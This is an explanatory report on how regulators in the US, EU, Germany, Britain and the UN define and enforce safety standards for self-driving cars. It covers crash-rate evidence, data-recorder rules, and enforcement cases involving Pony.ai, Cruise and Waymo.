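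Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so they need far more miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company would need

*n* = 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused the crash.

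A legislature could set a maximum death rate for self-driving cars, but no company could show through road tests that it met the limit before launching a service, because it would need the service to accumulate enough miles. Regulators can instead set a standard for more frequent harms, such as injuries, or rely on simulations and track tests. They can also let a company start small and expand as evidence accumulates. Each option assumes something, for example that fewer minor injuries will mean fewer deaths, or that a simulation includes the situations that kill people.

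It is feasible to drive enough miles to test a car's rate of smaller crashes. By the rule of three, about 640,000 miles would be enough to show a rate below 4.7 crashes per million miles, but only if the car had no crashes, including those caused by other vehicles. Other vehicles caused most of the contacts in Uber's test record, so a real fleet would need more miles and a comparison that allows for some crashes.

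### Crash rates without a driver

The best evidence now comes from commercial service. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates matched by location, road type and vehicle type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Serious injuries were also significantly less common overall, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

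Insurance claims show a similar result. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) studied 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large when compared with people driving recent car models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

Waymo employees wrote the first study, and Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re produced the second. Waymo's involvement is a reason for outside researchers to repeat the analysis. The company could not choose which crashes to include in the first study, because they came from mandatory federal reports, but it did supply the mileage. Human crash rates are also uncertain because people don't report every minor collision to the police, and matching by location cannot remove every difference between a robotaxi's trips and other people's.

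Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, has argued that companies need far more miles before anyone can draw conclusions about deaths. That holds for this study. At the average US rate, 56.7 million miles would result in about 0.6 deaths, so a car no safer than average would more likely than not have no deaths over that distance.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on the roads where they have operated, but much weaker evidence that they cause fewer deaths. Waymo's record doesn't show whether a competitor's cars, with different sensors and software, are safe, although a rule based on mileage counts both companies' miles the same way.

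Much of this research depends on a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver assistance systems. California's 2026 rules require the same reports from test and commercial fleets, and would keep the June 2025 version in force in the state if NHTSA withdrew the order. The briefing for California's legislators reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months, and 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021. It gave no crash rate for human drivers as a comparison, and in many of the reported crashes another driver hit the self-driving car, so the totals alone are little evidence of how safe the cars are.

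### The recorder after fourteen years

Nevada's requirement to save sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision has lasted much better than its requirement for a switch. California still requires a separate recorder in test and commercial cars, and companies must keep the data for three years, as in Nevada's 2012 rules. The recorder is just as useful when nobody is in the driver's seat, and perhaps more so, since there is no driver to interview.

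The rule also left room for the technology to change, because it specified a device and a length of time but not the sensors a car had to use. It didn't depend on predicting which failures would matter, since investigators can use the data to study failures nobody foresaw.

The federal order uses the same period. It covers a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so switching off at the last moment does not exempt a crash from reporting. The shared number does not show that NHTSA took it from Nevada, but California's 2026 rules directly link crash reports to recorded data. After a company files the federal crash report, the department can ask for technical data from the 30 seconds before the collision, including the car's steering and braking commands and video of what it was tracking. The department can ask for similar data about system failures that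 did not end in a crash.

California's recorder rule requires data for a collision that happens while the car is "operating in autonomous mode". Read literally, it would not cover a crash just after the automation shuts off. Uber's software disengaged 0.02 seconds before the impact in Tempe, and in October 2021 a Pony.ai car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. A recorder that runs continuously would probably have captured both crashes anyway.

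Recording the 30 seconds before a collision can also miss harm that happens afterward. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. A recorder that met the minimum requirement could have saved the 30 seconds before the impact but nothing about the dragging. AB 3061 would have required companies to describe events from 30 seconds before a collision until it was over.

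## How have later laws defined safe enough?

Nevada and California both required self-driving cars to be safe, but neither defined "safe". Later laws mostly define safety by comparison with a human driver. They differ over which driver to compare against, who makes the comparison, and whether a government checks it before the car goes on sale.

### The European Union's numbers

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. They must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. A driverless bus therefore has to be at least as safe as an ordinary bus, which may be harder than being as safe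 as an ordinary car.

The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria, which set how much remaining risk is acceptable. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on EU accident data. The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

A rate per hour also means different things at different speeds. At an average of *v* miles per hour,

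deaths per mile = 10⁻⁷ / *v*.

At 25 miles per hour, the suggested rate equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US average of 1.09. At 10 miles per hour, it equals 1 death per 100 million miles, so a slow shuttle could kill two and a half times as many people per mile as a robotaxi and still meet the rate. Proving the rate on the road before approval would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death.

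The test scenarios are much easier to check. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour, or a cyclist at up to 15. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before any impact.

Another scenario covers a road user who cuts in front of the vehicle. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time remaining before impact is above

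*T* = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the maximum braking, *ρ* is the delay before braking starts, and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

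The assumed delay of 0.1 seconds is far shorter than a person's reaction time. Elsewhere, the same regulation assumes that approaching drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. In this scenario, therefore, the EU bases its standard on what a machine can do.

The braking figures also reflect a judgement about who should bear the risk. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation assumes gentle braking of 2.4 metres per second squared if passengers are standing, because harder braking could throw them over. For a pedestrian or cyclist, it assumes 6 metres per second squared, even if passengers are standing.

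Uber's crash in Tempe shows why rules with numbers like these also need a broader duty. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour) when it hit Elaine Herzberg, so the pedestrian scenario would not have applied, but the EU's general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions would have. The regulation's examples of events to plan for include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's software did not account for.

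The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management (its company-wide system for finding and controlling risks) and verifies the manufacturer's documents through spot checks and tests. An equivalency clause lets a manufacturer depart from the standard scenario figures if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles also limits registrations to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to lift that limit, but only for cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at up to 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. The tests include objects placed behind curves and on ramps. However, the manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object"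 that its system must detect. If it chose a standing child, the standard tests might not show whether the car would detect a child lying down.

### Germany's technical supervisor

EU approval covers the vehicle and leaves each member state free to regulate how it operates on the road. Germany had already passed a law in 2021 that allows Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. The law sets results that the vehicle must achieve and also requires a person to be involved.

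The required results are broad. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic law, avoid accidents and reach a minimal risk condition. If it cannot avoid harming someone, it must not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it will operate.

The required person is the technical supervisor, who can work from an office and need not watch any one vehicle continuously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to allow it. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the vehicle, which amounts to a remote version of Nevada's disengage switch. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering or similar technical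 qualification.

This staffing rule relies less on human vigilance than the requirement for a safety driver does, because the supervisor makes decisions about a stopped vehicle. It could still become outdated if software learns to pass a broken-down lorry reliably, because Germany would then be requiring engineers to approve routine manoeuvres. The EU regulation, by contrast, treats a remote operator as optional.

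### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* indirectly extends this comparison to machines. Under the Act, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an "acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction.

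The human benchmark comes from a separate statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must take into account. The government has to write those principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and ensuring that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

A careful and competent driver is a higher benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that these people drive 10% of all miles but cause 40% of crashes. The other drivers cause 60% of crashes over 90% of miles, so their crash rate is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds of the average. A self-driving car would need a crash rate a third below average to match them. The real figure is hard to find because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully.

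The second aim could fail even if every car met the first. If self-driving cars had a third fewer crashes per mile but led people to travel twice as far, total crashes would rise by a third. Whether this counts as better road safety depends on whether the government measures crashes per mile or in total, which the Act does not specify.

In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, put forward three options for how safe the vehicles should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. When the government later proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated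 vehicles* (2026). Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

The department published ten draft principles in June 2026. Among other things, they require a vehicle to respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and interact safely with emergency services, but none includes a number. The department considered a target such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle met it. Police data on collisions are also unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

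These are good reasons to avoid a numerical target for now, but the department is left assuming that if each vehicle behaves as a careful driver would, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems, which would use a driver good enough to train as an examiner as the benchmark.

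A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles one junction well can usually handle a similar one. Software can fail in ways that an examiner would not think to test. The Act partly allows for this by requiring an annual review of the fleet's performance. It also lets the transport secretary suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, even though the "acceptably low risk" standard for approval suggests a much higher bar for intervening.

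Britain has not yet authorised any vehicle under the Act. The scheme was not in force in June 2026, when the department said that Britain had no self-driving vehicles operating at scale. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until those principles take effect. Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

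### The United Nations and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries check vehicles differently. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027 as the expected start date.

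Regulation 185 uses nearly the same benchmark as Britain, a "competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both versions as focused on outcomes, but manufacturers demonstrate those outcomes mainly through documents. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

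A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car will not present an unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night". The manufacturer divides it into smaller claims, for example that the sensors can detect a person in dark clothing and that the car can then stop in time. It gives evidence for each one, such as track tests, simulations or road data, and explains why that evidence is enough. A reviewer can then look for missing claims or weak evidence.

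If Arizona had required a safety case from Uber, the company would have had to claim that its operators would take over in an emergency. Its records of 18 operators breaking the phone policy would have been evidence against that claim. But a safety case helps only if the company includes unfavorable evidence or the reviewer knows to ask for it. A department without technical expertise, like Nevada's in 2012, might also struggle to find the flaw in several hundred pages of argument.

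Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that the draft global technical regulation sets no numerical performance thresholds and requires no particular technology. Some of its duties are worded as absolute, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Others are vague, such as the manufacturer's duty to keep the remaining risk below an "unreasonable" level. The draft also requires manufacturers to undergo regular audits, monitor their vehicles in service, report safety problems and fit a data storage system.

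The UN group is still working out what the human benchmark means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal that recognises at least two assessment methods. One compares the system with a model of a reference driver in the same situation, and the other checks for particular behaviours. A further draft, also titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers combine methods and does not presume that any method is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard through assessments that measure different things. The group planned to discuss these assessments again in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

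Adoption of the global technical regulation does not bind the United States, because each country decides through its own process whether to put it into law. Sidley thought the United States almost certainly would not copy the text. China's representative said that China's national rules were based on the draft but added more detailed provisions.

### Bills in Congress and a permit in Texas

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026), introduced in Congress on 5 February, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case. The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would also have to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain and the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria, and explain how the vehicle achieves listed competencies,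 such as responding to school buses and obeying traffic law.

The manufacturer would not need anyone's approval. It would certify that its safety case was complete and give it to NHTSA on request, so a weak argument could go unread outside the company until after a crash. The EU and Britain require a government decision before the sale, which takes longer but gives someone outside the company a reason to read the argument first.

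The bill would also limit state law. A state could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed the required safety case, even if NHTSA had never read it. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, which examined a January draft with the same central wording, suggests that states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence. States could require reports of serious crashes only under rules identical to the new federal ones, which could stop California from keeping the requirements of NHTSA's current reporting order in force for those crashes.

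Sidley also pointed out that the draft conflicted with the requirement to write federal vehicle standards in "objective terms", a requirement courts enforce strictly. The draft's competencies depended on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". NHTSA could write an objective rule about what a safety case must contain, but it would have much more trouble penalising a company whose case covered every required topic and reached the wrong conclusion.

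A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. By mid-June the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on it, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The truck framework in that paper's title had passed only the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, not the full House. The committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill.

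The truck framework would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. This benchmark is lower than Britain's if "human-driven" means driven by an average driver. The framework would also require a person aboard any automated truck or bus carrying placarded hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would need commercial qualifications and have to work in the United States, and their time monitoring a vehicle would count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

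The federal framework separates safety from jobs more than California's vetoed AB 316 did. Whether it requires a person depends on the cargo or passengers, and it helps workers separately through training grants.

Texas used to let companies operate without a state permit, which made it attractive to Tesla and Aurora. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, a company has needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles since 2026 to run driverless vehicles commercially. The company must state that each vehicle carries a recorder, meets federal requirements, can obey traffic law, and can reach a minimal risk condition if its automation fails. It must also give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicles.

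The Texas law sets no level of safety and relies on the company's own statement, much as Nevada did in 2012 and Arizona in 2018. Its main addition is that the department can suspend or restrict an authorisation if it finds that the vehicles endanger the public.

### The equipment and people these laws still require

The table shows who judges safety under each law or bill, and some of the equipment, staff and documents it requires.

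| Law or bill | Who judges safety, and when | Equipment, staff or documents it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, 2022 | Approval authority, before sale | Recorder, and a way for passengers to stop the vehicle |
| German law, 2021 | Federal and state authorities, before operation | Technical supervisor and data storage |
| British Act, 2024 | Transport secretary, before use, with a yearly review of the whole fleet | A company responsible for each vehicle |
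| UN regulation, 2026 | Approval authority, before sale | Safety case, audits and data storage |
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Manufacturer, before sale | Safety case, and a way for passengers to stop the vehicle |
| BUILD America 250 Act (bill) | Manufacturer, under a standard not yet written | Safety case, and a person aboard for some loads |
| Texas law, in effect from 2026 | Company, before commercial service | Recorder and an emergency plan |

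None of these is a pure performance standard, but they generally let a company choose its own sensors and software. They avoid the mistake in Nevada's 2011 definition, which described a self-driving car partly by its use of satellite positioning.

A rule about results works only if the vehicle has a data recorder, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it drove as a careful person would have. The EU requires that investigators be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of logged events before a crash triggers the recorder, the same interval Nevada used.

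NHTSA's proposal to drop the brake pedal left open how a passenger would stop the vehicle. The EU regulation requires a way for passengers to request a safe stop, as would the SELF DRIVE Act, an American bill, but neither specifies a button or a pedal. The bill would also prohibit federal standards from requiring manual controls that serve only a human driver in such a vehicle, a change NHTSA has been making one standard at a time.

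### Two hard cases for the human benchmark

"As safe as a careful and competent driver" is an imprecise standard when a car is safer in one way and more dangerous in another. Suppose careful drivers injure 100 people over some distance, and a self-driving fleet injures 60 over the same distance. Ten of the 60 are hurt because the cars brake hard on a clear motorway after mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, a mistake a careful driver would never make.

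The fleet passes under the EU's definition, which concerns the overall level of risk. It might fail Britain's draft principle on predictable behaviour, and the ten crashes look like a breach of the UN duty not to cause a collision. A court judging a human driver would examine the one act of braking and ignore the crashes that driver had avoided over the years.

A regulator should usually use the overall figure to decide whether the fleet may operate, because banning it would mean 40 more injuries. But the new kind of crash still matters because every car runs the same software, so a mistake that is rare today could become common across the fleet after one update or a change in the weather. The regulator could reasonably approve the fleet on condition that the company investigates each such crash and fixes the cause.

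The choice is harder when some people gain and others lose. Suppose 80 of the 100 people injured by careful drivers are vehicle occupants and 20 are pedestrians. A second fleet also injures 60 people, but 30 are occupants and 30 are pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 40%, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the ride, face 50% more risk.

The EU's definition counts everyone together, so this fleet meets it too. The regulation does forbid putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of people outside it. But that clause governs what the system does in an emergency, and a fleet could obey it and still injure more pedestrians because its sensors detect them poorly.

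Britain's draft deals with the problem more directly but inconsistently. The consultation document says that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. The draft principle rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which allows some increase. Whether a 50% rise is disproportionate depends on whether the government compares it with the pedestrians' earlier risk or with the 50 injuries that occupants avoid.

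A rule that no group's injury rate may rise would be clearer and fairer to pedestrians. But it would be harder to enforce, because small groups such as wheelchair users are in few crashes, so a fleet might drive for years before a difference showed up. Staged tests with wheelchair users could reveal a detection problem much sooner, though they wouldn't show how often it would injure someone.

The best evidence so far is against such a trade-off. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's figures, which show that its vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The department cautions that other operators' vehicles, or future services in Britain, may perform differently.

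## What happened when regulators enforced a general safety standard?

California's rules let the DMV act against a company whose cars pose an "unreasonable risk" to the public. The rules set no numerical threshold for that risk, so the department has had to decide case by case how much is too much. It has made these decisions after something went wrong on the road, when the company already had its permit.

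### Two companies lost permits under the 2018 rules

When California first allowed driverless cars in April 2018, the department could penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It did this to just two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, before the rules changed in 2026, according to the California State Assembly's briefing.

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign moments after its automation shut down. NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding differences, which arise because computers store many decimal numbers only approximately. Such a difference could cause one of the car's self-checks to wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its position.

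The department withdrew Pony.ai's permit before NHTSA had explained the crash. The company corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the correction in a recall of three vehicles. By late 2022 California had restored the permit on the condition that Pony.ai use a safety driver. The company lost its permit a second time, apparently over safety violations involving its test drivers, and later moved its operations out of the state.

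A safety check failed in Pony.ai's car. A rule requiring cars to monitor their own position and shut down after an error would not have prevented the crash, because the car did both. Under the general standard, the department could act without knowing which part had caused the crash.

Cruise was a harder case because it ran a commercial service. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, let Cruise expand its service to 24 hours a day. Within days, its cars blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles could have shut the service down, but it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

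Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents without making any one car safer. The arrangement also needed Cruise's consent. If Cruise had refused, the department could only have chosen between suspension and doing nothing, although the threat of suspension gave Cruise a good reason to agree.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that its passenger service would not return.

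The suspension followed both a dangerous manoeuvre and an incomplete account of it, so it does not show how the department would have judged the manoeuvre alone. The camera had recorded what happened, but the department depended on Cruise to show it the whole recording, and a general standard is hard to apply when the company controls the evidence. Under the 2026 rules, the department can take enforcement action against a company solely for failing to answer its preliminary request for information.

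### What the department gained in April 2026

The new rules added penalties short of suspension. The department can now:

- cut the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area
- limit where they drive, by geography, type of road or weather
- shorten their hours
- require a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions

The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The department can now impose restrictions like those in its bargain with Cruise without needing a company's agreement.

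The rules still let regulators act on a broad ground, an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" fits Cruise's crash, in which the car made an existing injury worse, and might also cover a car that delays an ambulance.

The new penalties are all prescriptive, and one is a staffing rule. The department uses a general standard to decide whether to intervene, then issues a specific order about roads, hours or staffing. Unlike Nevada's 2012 requirements, such an order applies to one company and can end when that company fixes the fault.

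### Waymo's freeway order

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones in California. The company paused its freeway rides that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By late July it was returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

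The problem recurred despite the fix. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind them, and video showed a patrol vehicle swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

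On 11 November the department barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department's spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

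Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reported on 18 November that the department wanted proof that the cars could reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it had given no timeline. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have lifted the ban.

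A limit on crashes per mile would not have led to this order, because there had been no crash. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all driverless miles, and the cars drive very few of those miles near people repairing a freeway. They could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be an unreasonable danger to a road crew.

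The order came five days after the traffic break and left most of Waymo's service running. Under the 2018 rules, the department would have had to either negotiate, as it had with Cruise, or suspend the permit for a service that carried 1.37 million passengers in California in September 2025. The department had been able to invoke "unreasonable risk" for years, but the new penalties made that easier to do against a large company.

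But Waymo could not have known in advance how many incursions were too many, and "effective corrective action" is no more precise. A company with a less cautious regulator, or better lawyers, might have kept driving while it argued about what the standard meant. The department also let freeway service resume after the first round of incidents, and road workers were at risk when the correction proved inadequate.

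### Could an equipment rule have caught this failure?

None of the parts Nevada required in 2012 would have kept the cars out of the construction zone, because nobody was in the driver's seat to use a switch or respond to an alert.

A legislator who had foreseen the problem could have required every car to receive an electronic feed of road closures. That might have helped on Route 101 if the feed was accurate and up to date, but it would not have helped with a police officer weaving across Interstate 280. The feed could also have given false reassurance whenever a crew moved its cones without updating it.

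A safety driver would have had a better chance of keeping the car out of the work zone, since a person who sees cones and workers knows not to drive in. But a rule requiring one would have had to cover every freeway trip, which would have ruled out driverless service on freeways. The driver would also have had to stay alert through long stretches of uneventful driving, and the vigilance experiments suggest that many would not.

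A staged test might have been the most practical way to find the fault early. The department could have asked Waymo to drive its cars up to a closed lane on a track, with cones, workers and trucks in different positions, and set a pass mark. This would have been a narrow performance standard like the EU's test scenarios, with the same weakness as equipment rules: someone has to think of the situation beforehand. The general standard didn't require anyone to anticipate the situation, but the department used it to ban the cars from freeways only after more than a dozen recorded incursions, a recall and a second set of incidents.

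### Blocked streets and the San Francisco blackout

A stopped car is in a minimal risk condition for its own passengers. But if it stops in front of a fire engine, it may endanger someone in a burning building several streets away. Crash statistics would not record that harm, and the company could reasonably claim that its car had done what it was designed to do.

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request for commercial service throughout the city, citing 911 calls about cars that had blocked lanes for several minutes to hours. In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the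 senator's office.

The largest incident was the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to traffic signals and Waymo's cars made their 1,593 long stops. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, including the one on which they were on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets. Waymo later updated its software to handle dark signals better.

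The official figure counts about 1,500 stops, which the senator's office described as stalled vehicles, though one car can stop several times. The 31 calls are perhaps more revealing, and that isn't many for an emergency line to handle in one evening.

AB 1777, the 2024 law that also lets emergency officials get a driverless car moved, was already due to take effect in July 2026. Together with the department's rules, it sets several specific requirements:

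| Requirement | Kind of rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency line within 30 seconds | Performance standard | How many staff to employ |
| Have someone answer who can tell what the car is doing | Staffing rule | Whether that person can solve the problem |
| Fit a two-way voice device in the car | Equipment rule | Its design |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | Performance standard | How the cars get out |
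| Accept police notices for traffic violations | Enforcement of the general duty to obey traffic law | What happens afterwards |

The 30-second limit is as specific as a rule about a switch, but it is still a performance standard because a company could meet it with a large call centre, better software that produces fewer calls, or both. Telephone records make it easy to check. Its weakness is that answering a call quickly does not ensure that the road is cleared, which is probably why the rules also specify what the person answering must know.

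The two-minute rule creates an electronic boundary, or geofence, around an emergency. In the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the manufacturer must "direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes a stricter duty to get the cars out within that time. The difference would have mattered in the blackout, because a company can send an instruction to a thousand cars in seconds while many remain stuck at dark intersections.

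A company that breaks a geofence can have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News. The police notices have no set penalties. An officer who sees a driverless car break traffic law leaves a notice with the car's registration papers, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the department, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police don't have to send a copy, so the department relies on the company to report its own violations. A human driver with enough tickets pays fines and loses their licence, but it is unclear what the department will do when a company gets many notices. It could perhaps use them as evidence for restricting a permit.

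### How SB 1246 changed before it passed

AB 1777 required companies to answer the phone but not to send anyone. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argued on behalf of California's cities that this could leave local emergency crews to deal with the cars on their own. SB 1246 was meant to close this gap. SEIU California, a union, sponsored the bill, and police and firefighters' groups supported it. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*), and it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

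The best-known objection came from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) accused the bill of replacing performance-based rules with "inflexible mandates with arbitrary criteria". The foundation was writing in April about a draft that the legislature later changed substantially. The table compares that draft, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), with the enacted law. The last column draws mainly on the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

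| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Help at the scene | A technician arrives within 10 minutes | The company dispatches a technician immediately, and the department issues guidelines on reasonable response times |
| Remote support | At least one remote worker for every three passenger cars | Enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions |
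| Who may do the work | Remote staff and technicians in the United States with California licences | Remote drivers in the United States with licences valid in California |
| Moving a car | An emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial car | For cars without manual controls, remote staff can put the car in neutral, move it as directed or turn it off |
| Blocked roads | Clear the car within 5 minutes, or 30 if it needs towing or field staff | Penalties for blocking emergency operations for more than 30 minutes |

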